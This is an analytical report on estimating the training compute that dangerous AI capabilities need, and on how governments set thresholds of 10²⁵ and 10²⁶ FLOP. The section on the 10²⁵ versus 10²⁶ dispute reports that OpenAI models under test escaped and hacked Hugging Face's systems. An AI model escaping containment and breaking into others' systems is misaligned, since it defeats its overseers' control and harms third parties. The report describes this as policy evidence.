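The small exponent makes the method very sensitive to its inputs. An error in the slowdown factor or the required length is raised to the power of 1 ÷ 0.154, or 6.5, so an input that is wrong by a factor of two changes the compute estimate by a factor of 90. The table repeats Liu's calculation for the same paper with two slowdown factors and both versions of the law.

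| Slowdown factor | Published law (FLOP) | Corrected law (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10³⁴ | 1 × 10³² |
| 53 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10²⁸ |

Nobody has measured the slowdown factor properly. The figure of 53 is the median from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Liu estimates 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed, correctly 60% to 70% of the time, whether their partner was human. Trained experts are probably better judges than casual players, so their slowdown factor would be even smaller, which would raise the compute estimate.

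The least certain factor in this decomposition also affects the estimate most, so measuring it would be the best first step toward a narrower interval. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to do this, in which volunteers would read text one word at a time, stop when they were 90% sure of its source, and earn rewards for speed and accuracy.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The method assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. Otherwise a judge could identify the model by its mistakes. The reverse is not true, since a program can play Go better than any person in a style no person would use. Imitating scientists perfectly would therefore be enough to automate their work, but another way of automating it may need less compute, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound.

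The bound is very uncertain. Epoch AI's default inputs give a central 70% interval of about 10 to 290 for the slowdown factor and an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length. If the errors are independent, these inputs and the published law imply a median of about 10³⁴ FLOP and a 90% interval from about 10²³ to 10⁴⁶. That interval spans 23 orders of magnitude, though Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20.

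Part of the distribution lies below the compute of models that already exist and have not transformed the economy. Epoch AI therefore lowers the probability of values near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch AI also shrinks each value's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of the original, so 10³⁴ would become about 10³¹·⁴. The five sevenths is a judgement about how loose the bound is, so the final distribution is partly a direct guess.

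Barnett's own estimates still depend heavily on judgement. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gives 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as the central estimate. Barnett writes in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, even allowing for scientific text being harder to learn than ordinary web pages. Barnett's personal distribution in that piece is centred on 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If it follows a bell curve on a log scale, its 90% interval runs from about 10²⁷ to 10³⁷ FLOP.

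Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how the result changes with different inputs. In one version of the model, replacing the published scaling law with the corrected one lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. In another version, requiring text ten times as long to pass for human moved the median date for transformative AI from 2033 to 2057.

The upper bound also depends on the value of E. At the median inputs, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.006, but Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, five times as large. If human writing is more predictable than the fitted E implies, by 0.03, the model's excess loss would level off at 0.03 in this formula. A human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would then recognise its writing within about 4,100 tokens, however much compute the developer used. The error could also go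 the other way. Liu collects other estimates of how unpredictable English is, and most are higher than the one implied by the published law. A higher value would make imitation easier.

### What models near 10²⁶ FLOP already do

With a slowdown factor of 10, the published law implies that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could pass for human for about 220 tokens, and the corrected law implies about 370, which is not much longer than a paper's abstract.

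Models of about this size already do parts of scientific work. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce published research results, and had nearly solved it fifteen months later. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Mythos may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov noted, but no developer could have paid for anything close to 10³⁴ FLOP.

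Better methods explain some of this gap. The bound assumes the methods of about 2022, and four years of sixfold annual progress would lower it by about three orders of magnitude, to around 10³¹ FLOP. That is still a hundred thousand times the compute of these models.

None of this refutes the bound, because transformative AI has not arrived and may need far more compute than today's models used. But an upper bound does not help a government choose between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which requires an estimate of how little compute might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A threshold near the bound would cover no existing model, not even OpenAI's o3, which matched a team of virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2025.

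The bound is loose partly because it uses prediction error (loss) alone to measure ability, which misses improvements like those from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. A policy proposal from November 2026 has the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

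Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but saw three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first two objections apply equally to a forecast that converts loss into capability.

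### How much text there is

A shortage of text could limit training before a shortage of compute does. The best-known estimate of the supply, *Will We Run Out of Data?* by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is a Fermi calculation. It multiplies the number of web pages by the average amount of text on each to get the raw stock, then adjusts for the share that is good enough for training and for training on the same text more than once. It then compares the result with the growth of training datasets to estimate when developers will have used all the text.

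The answer changed a great deal between the two versions.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | High-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, separately from the rest | All public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition |
| Stock | About 9 trillion high-quality words, within a factor of two | About 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion |
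| When developers will have used it all | High-quality text before 2026, the rest between 2030 and 2050 | Between 2026 and 2032 |

By 2024, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as curated sources, and that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. Villalobos and colleagues therefore stopped treating high-quality text as a separate, small supply.

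Later training runs have confirmed that the first version's category was too narrow. The 36 trillion tokens in the European Commission's example are about 30 trillion words, well above the top of the 2022 interval for high-quality text. Developers also generate text with other models, so some of those words may not be new human writing. But datasets kept growing despite the forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A somewhat wider interval would not have fixed the forecast, because the mistake was in which text it counted.

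The 2024 interval for the date has only just begun, so nobody can score it yet. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens is about an eighth of the central estimate of the stock. Developers may never use the whole stock if they rely more on generated text and reinforcement learning, which would make the forecast hard to score.

The scaling law converts the stock of text into a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so compute, which is 6ND, equals 0.3D². The central estimate of 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with an interval from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹. Because compute grows with the square of D, the interval widens from one order of magnitude for text to two for compute.

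A balanced run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 6% of the central estimate of available text, so a government can't count on a text shortage to keep developers below current thresholds. A run of 10³⁴ FLOP, the Direct Approach's median, would need about 180,000 trillion tokens, or 600 times the central estimate. Barnett doesn't expect a lack of data to hold AI back, because developers can generate more of it or train on images and video. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models trained on less than one full pass through their data, so it gives little evidence of what happens when most of the data is repeated or generated.

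### How much hazardous text a capability needs

The total amount of training text is a poor guide to any particular danger. A model might learn a dangerous skill from a tiny part of its training data, or from ordinary material that nobody would think to remove. No scaling law relates dangerous skills to the specific data that teaches them, but developers and researchers have begun to remove hazardous material and measure what a model can still do.

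The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with 57.5 without the removal. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the removed material.

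Filtering worked much better for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the full dataset, and others on a version from which an automated filter had removed text related to biological threats. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the filtered models did little better than chance. Their general abilities were about the same as the unfiltered models', and filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

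Differences between the two subjects may explain part of the contrast. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have, and the knowledge needed to repair a flaw overlaps with the knowledge needed to exploit it. A computer can also run an attempted attack and check immediately whether it worked, so reinforcement learning can build the skill without any text about attacks. Hazardous biology depends more on specialised facts, which appear in fewer documents, and on laboratory experience. A model can't test an experimental procedure by running a program.

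But the two tests differed in model size and type of task as well as in subject. Moonshot tested a leading model on hacking tasks, while O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on factual questions. By the 6ND rule, their models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 1/4,000 of 10²⁶. A larger model might work out from general biology some of what a small one has to read. Filtering may also remove facts more effectively than reasoning ability, in which case a practical biology test would show a smaller effect than the multiple-choice questions did.

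Neither result shows how much hazardous text is enough. Comparing a model trained on such text with one trained without it gives only two points, and fitting a curve would require results for several amounts of text at several model sizes. Until those results exist, a compute estimate for a biological capability should state whether it assumes filtered data, because two models with the same training compute could differ greatly in biological knowledge. For hacking, the Kimi result gives little reason to raise the compute estimate much when a developer has filtered the data.

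## Compute thresholds in law and what they were based on

Governments have had to set compute thresholds without knowing how much compute a dangerous capability needs. They chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP for general-purpose models. None published an estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous, and the reasons they gave mostly concerned the most advanced models of the time.

### The thresholds and the reasons given for them

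| Law or order | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government and share the results of safety tests | Revoked in 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | The same | Revoked in 2025 |
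| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on the trained model | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (only developers with revenue above $500 million) | In force |

European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a "systemic risk". It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can have them without being able to do anything dangerous. The European Commission said at the time that the threshold covered the leading models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, about 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold was just below both.

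President Biden's executive order, signed two months earlier, set its general threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, above every existing model and five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The order gives no calculation for the number, which was to apply only until the Department of Commerce worked out its own technical definition.

The order's lower threshold for biology, 10²³, came closest to being based on danger. The order singled out models trained on DNA or protein sequences because of the harm they might enable, and these models are so much smaller than language models that a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them all. But the order gives no calculation for either number.

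California's legislature used the 10²⁶ FLOP figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed in 2025, after the order had ended. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents SB 53 as a requirement for the largest AI companies. The law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, which according to the National Law Review involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the law gives no reason why a model would need 10²⁶ FLOP to cause that much harm.

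California also ties updates of its compute threshold to the state of the industry. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold, the department could follow this instruction by recommending a threshold ten times higher, even if models just above the old threshold had proved dangerous. The department must also consider similar thresholds in other laws, so one government's choice can help justify another's.

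California's compute threshold is also slow to change. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments replaced this power with the annual report, so any change now needs new legislation. The same amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

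New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Like California's, they deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both as inspired by California's law. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 used the same 10²⁶ threshold, but also required that the compute had cost more than $100 million.

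### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but don't claim that any of these numbers marks where danger begins. They consider compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, and they stress how uncertain the risk is at any given amount of compute. They think that regulators should use thresholds to identify which models to look at and to make developers put enough resources into understanding them, and that tests of each model should then determine which safeguards it needs.

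The argument for basing legal thresholds on compute is mainly practical. A developer can calculate the training compute before the run starts, but can't test capabilities until there is a model. The companies that rent out the chips can check the amount of compute without learning the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a threshold tends to spare small developers.

How much an error matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses a threshold that requires notification and testing, the developer loses some time and money. Heim and Koessler would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the regulator may not look at it at all. This difference favours a low threshold for notification and testing. The argument is weaker for a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards, and weaker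 still for one that bans the training run.

Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower a compute threshold. Reasons to raise it would be tests showing that models just above it pose little risk, and cheaper compute, which brings more small developers above a fixed threshold.

### What training compute leaves out

A fixed threshold covers fewer models of a given capability as methods improve. If methods become six times more efficient each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would take only about 5 × 10²² FLOP three years later. Lowering the threshold from time to time could deal with this. Epoch AI accepts that remedy for better pretraining methods in an article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The article's main concern is that an operation now adds more to a model's capabilities in some parts of the process than in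 others.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of how a model can become much more capable with little extra training compute. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, so a simple total was a reasonable guide. OpenAI's o1 later scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions in its high-effort setting, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model that Epoch AI thinks it was built on. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 10% for reinforcement learning and have a much more capable model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

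Other uses of compute may not be counted at all. For a distilled model, regulators typically count only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train the large model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers also use compute to generate training text and to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate training text but Biden's order did not, so the same model could have had different totals under the two rules.

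Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU law, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice and finds that none of them deals with the compute a model uses after training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can reason at length or try many times. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but AISI's hacking tests show the same effect on a smaller scale.

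Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. That holds only if the methods stay the same. Ansari cites earlier work that lists four ways to stay below a threshold and still get a highly capable model: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute to run the model.

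These criticisms weaken the case for treating models below the threshold as safe more than the case for looking closely at models above it. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear among the models that use the most compute. If it is right, a threshold can help regulators find models to test, provided they have another way to notice capable models below it.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

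A regulator also needs to know how many models to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They forecast these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The forecast is a Fermi estimate. Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI and project how fast it will grow. They assign 40% of each year's compute to training released models for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, based on how developers divided it between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, training the models in their data took 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini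 Ultra accounted for 37% of that, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90%.

The intervals are narrow, extending by less than a factor of two either way, partly because of the growth rate assumed for total compute. Kumar and Manning had two sources for this rate, which gave 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1, and let the rate vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ninety per cent of their simulated rates therefore fall between about 3.3 and 4.9. The historical rate of 6.3 is more than four standard deviations above the median, so it is practically impossible in the simulation even though it came from one of the two sources. Over four years, growth at 6.3-fold would produce 5.6 times as much compute as growth at 4.1-fold. Kumar and Manning also report results for other weightings, which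 a regulator planning staff numbers should consider alongside the headline intervals.

The counts also rest on Epoch AI's estimates of compute, many of which come from outsiders rather than developers. If all of them were four times too high, as Nesov's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.x may have been, the count of models above 10²⁶ would really be the count above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ suggests that at least some entries near the line belong below it. On the other hand, the counts leave out some models, especially smaller ones, because the database includes only those that are notable for reasons such as cost, citations or number of users.

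Not every model above a threshold becomes a case for a regulator. The EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and they may not apply to image and video generators. But companies that modify a covered model might take on duties of their own, which would add cases that the forecast leaves out.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year will use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore keep a regulator's workload fairly steady. But it would rise as training runs grew, while better methods reduced the compute needed for any particular capability, so models with a known dangerous capability would fall below a moving threshold sooner than a fixed one.

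### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

In 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the incident.

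In a statement of 4 December 2026, reported by IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish says that relying only on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules and could miss other capable models. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

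If McCandlish is right about the incident, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP broke into another company's systems, so that capability can be reached with less compute than that. This would be better evidence about danger than any of the reasons governments gave for their thresholds. It would not show that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low enough, because one incident gives only an upper limit on the compute required.

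David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which became public in October, classed models above that threshold as frontier models. Sacks responded on social media that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models, at roughly 10²⁷, and that established companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

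(The draft also drew criticism from the other side. Safety advocates said that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.)

Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ and Anthropic's disclosure may both be accurate, since the largest training runs can take far more compute than some other leading models. The largest run sets the highest threshold that would still cover any model. But to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, a threshold has to be below the compute used to train the most efficient of them, and Anthropic's figures show that some very capable models took less than a tenth of Sacks's figure.

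Whether Sacks's worry about cost is justified depends on who can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most small firms could not. If computation per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, the same run will cost less than $3 million in five years. This supports Sacks's claim that a fixed threshold would "eventually" reach many more companies.

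A company-size test could answer much of this objection. SB 53 already limits its most demanding duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and McCandlish describes the proposed threshold as one for large developers. With a similar revenue test, a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without those duties. But a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's, and the regulator would learn less about it.

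Kumar and Manning's forecast gives a rough idea of how much extra work regulators would take on by setting a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. In April 2025, the lower threshold covered about 15 times as many models. Their median forecasts imply that it will cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028, because most new large models will be above both thresholds. The true ratio may be higher because the data are missing some smaller models.

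McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes a purely self-serving motive less likely, but it doesn't refute Sacks. Even if the rule covers more of Anthropic's models than anyone else's, it could still be a smaller burden for Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, than for a start-up with one model.

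### International limits set low on purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, proposes a much lower threshold. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, MIRI wants the limit to be well below any plausible estimate. The ban would start at about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, a model released in 2023.

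A limit this low is harder to enforce because much smaller clusters can exceed it. At the speed assumed above, 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than ten months. The draft would therefore require countries to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would take about five years to perform the same number of operations.

Anthropic's disclosure revived doubts about agreements of this kind. backslashN considers it bad news for plans that rely on monitoring compute. One of these, Plan A, would publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

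Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. A secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which is 100 times MIRI's proposed limit. That margin would last about two and a half years if methods kept improving sixfold a year, or a little over four years if they improved threefold. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better training methods, since a fixed limit on compute gives less protection each year that such research continues.

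## Widening a forecast and reporting it to policymakers

Suppose a government wants to set a compute threshold for a dangerous capability and asks an expert how much training compute a model needs to gain that capability. The expert answers 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and gives a 90% interval of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, a factor of ten either way. As is common, no model has shown the capability, the expert has no similar past forecasts that could be scored, and the expert judged the interval for the total directly. People's 90% intervals usually contain the truth only 30% to 60% of the time, so an adviser has to decide how much to widen this one before passing it on.

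### The stretch factor

A stretch factor is the number by which an interval's width, in orders of magnitude, must be multiplied to reach its stated hit rate. The simplest way to calculate it assumes that errors in orders of magnitude follow a bell curve, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations that an interval must extend on each side of its center to have a probability p of containing the truth. Its value is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 0.674 for a 50% interval.

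The expert's interval extends one order of magnitude either way. If it really were a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the error would be 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. But if intervals like this one contain the truth only half the time, the standard deviation is really 1 ÷ 0.674, or 1.48. A true 90% interval has to extend 1.645 of these larger standard deviations, which is 2.44 orders of magnitude. In general:

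stretch factor = z(stated confidence) ÷ z(hit rate)

With a factor of 2.4, the invented forecast becomes 10²⁴·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁴ FLOP. The table applies the formula to hit rates from earlier sections.

| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in typical experiments | 90% | about 50% | 2.4 |
| People asked for a single range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
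| People asked for each bound separately | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Software teams | 86% on average | 43% | 2.6 |
| Small language models | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Programming students | 98% | about 50% | 3.4 |
| People forecasting AI one year ahead | 80% | 78% | 1.0 |

Most of the factors are around 2.5, but an adviser shouldn't put much weight on their agreement. Hit rates for 90% intervals usually range from 30% to 60%, which gives factors from 4.3 down to 2.0. Small samples add more uncertainty. If an expert's 90% intervals have contained the true value 10 times out of 20, the true hit rate could easily be anywhere between 27% and 73%, and the right factor anywhere between 1.5 and nearly 5.

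A widening factor measured at one confidence level may not fit another. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for intervals with higher confidence, the share that contained the true value stayed at about 60%, so the required factor rose from 1.8 for 90% intervals to 2.8 for 99% intervals.

### What stretching misses

Real errors are often too extreme for a bell curve. The longest record of such errors comes from physics, where better instruments later show how far off the old measurements were. In 1961, the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a reported standard deviation of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 3.3 of those standard deviations higher. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff counted how often new values of such constants fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones, which would happen about 2% of the time if errors followed a bell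 curve. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that the actual share was between about 10% and 40%.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements from nuclear and particle physics. Errors of more than two standard deviations occurred 15% to 30% of the time, depending on the type of measurement, instead of the expected 5%. Errors of more than four standard deviations occurred about 5% of the time, roughly 700 times as often as a bell curve predicts. Widening the bell curve by a factor of 1.4 would match the 15% rate of errors beyond two standard deviations, but it would put only 0.4% of errors beyond four.

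Tails this fat can arise when some estimators judge their uncertainty correctly and others underestimate it severely. Most errors in the pooled record then look ordinary, while the most overconfident estimators produce the extreme ones. Shlyakhter describes this mixture with a number, *u*, that measures how far true standard deviations tend to exceed the stated ones. It is 0 for a bell curve, about 1 for physical measurements, and about 3 for United Nations population projections and US energy projections.

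At a *u* of 1, a 90% interval should be stretched by a factor of about 1.9 and a 99% interval by about 2.2. At a *u* of 3, the factors are about 3.8 and 4.9. The invented forecast would run from 10²⁵·¹ to 10²⁸·⁹ if its errors had the tails of physical measurements, and from 10²³·² to 10³⁰·⁸ if they had those of energy projections. The interval stretched by 2.4 lies between the two.

The energy figure is rough, because the US Department of Energy published low and high projections without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) assumed 68%, and a higher figure would have made the projections look even more overconfident. The analysis also left out about a quarter of the energy sectors, where the error was more than 100 times the stated standard deviation. Even so, the projections are a useful precedent for AI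 because they came in several rounds. Those made in 1987 for 1990 were somewhat closer than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the range were just as common. Projections for broad parts of the economy were no more reliable, relative to their ranges, than those for individual sectors.

Some estimators give a range with hard limits. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) tested this approach in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, and it did even worse than a bell curve, since it gives outcomes outside the range no probability.

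Stretching the interval also leaves its centre unchanged. Suppose the expert's interval is the right width, but forecasts of this kind are typically one order of magnitude too high. About half of such intervals will then miss the true value, and the right correction is to move this one down to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

The direction of past misses can show whether intervals are in the wrong place or just too narrow. If misses are independent and equally likely to be high or low, there is only about a 2% chance that nine or more of ten will be on the same side. Most of the AI errors in earlier sections made capabilities look further away than they were. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude, Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, and biosecurity experts expected models to match virologists years later than they did. These errors may share a cause, so they are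 weaker evidence than three independent misses. They are a good reason to widen a compute interval more on the low side than on the high side, but they don't show how far to move its centre.

An adviser can also correct the same fault twice. If an estimate multiplies four equally uncertain factors, allowing for a correlation of 0.5 between their errors makes the interval 1.6 times as wide. Whether the adviser should also stretch the interval depends on the source of the stretch factor. If it came from past forecasts that ignored correlation, their misses already reflect that mistake, and the adviser should apply the stretch factor alone. If it came from people's judgements of single quantities, it measures only their overconfidence about each factor, so the adviser should apply both corrections, which together widen the interval by 2.4 × 1.6, or about 3.9. The invented expert judged the whole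 quantity at once, so 2.4 is enough. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress grows with the length of the forecast, but a stretch factor measured on five-year forecasts already includes it.

Taking the worst case for every factor is a common alternative to stretching, but it gives no control over the final confidence level. In Shlyakhter's example of the cancer risk from benzene in soil, multiplying the extreme values gave about the same upper bound as the fat-tailed calculation with a *u* of 1. Shlyakhter calls this a coincidence and warns that the shortcut may not be cautious enough in other cases.

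### From an interval to a threshold

A regulator has to set a single threshold, however wide the forecast interval is. Setting it above the true requirement misses dangerous models, and setting it too low burdens developers of harmless ones. Suppose that the harm from either error grows in proportion to the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the threshold and the true requirement, and that missing dangerous models does nine times as much harm as an overregulation error of the same size.

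Raising the line slightly adds nine units of loss if the true requirement is below it and saves one unit if the requirement is above it. If *p* is the probability that the requirement is below the line, raising the line reduces the average loss as long as 9*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is below 10%. The best line is therefore the 10th percentile of the forecast. More generally, if missing dangerous models is *k* times as bad as overregulating, the requirement should have a probability of 1 ÷ (*k* + 1) of being below the line.

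| Cost of missing dangerous models, relative to overregulating | Best percentile | Line from the stated interval (FLOP) | Line from the stretched interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 25th | 10²⁶·⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 9 | 10th | 10²⁶·² | 10²⁵·¹ |
| 19 | 5th | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴·⁶ |
| 99 | 1st | 10²⁵·⁶ | 10²³·⁶ |

At nine to one, widening the interval lowers the best line from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the expert's central estimate has not changed. This 13-fold drop is larger than the tenfold gap between California's threshold and the European Union's. With a fat-tailed distribution instead of a stretched bell curve, the best line would be at about 10²⁵·⁶ FLOP for a *u* of 1 and 10²⁴·⁴ FLOP for a *u* of 3.

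A regulator who trusts the stated interval and sets the threshold at 10²⁶·² will believe there is a 10% chance that the capability needs less compute than that. If the stretched interval is right, the chance is 30%. The expected loss is then 3.6 units, compared with 2.6 for the best threshold, where one unit is the loss from overregulating by one order of magnitude.

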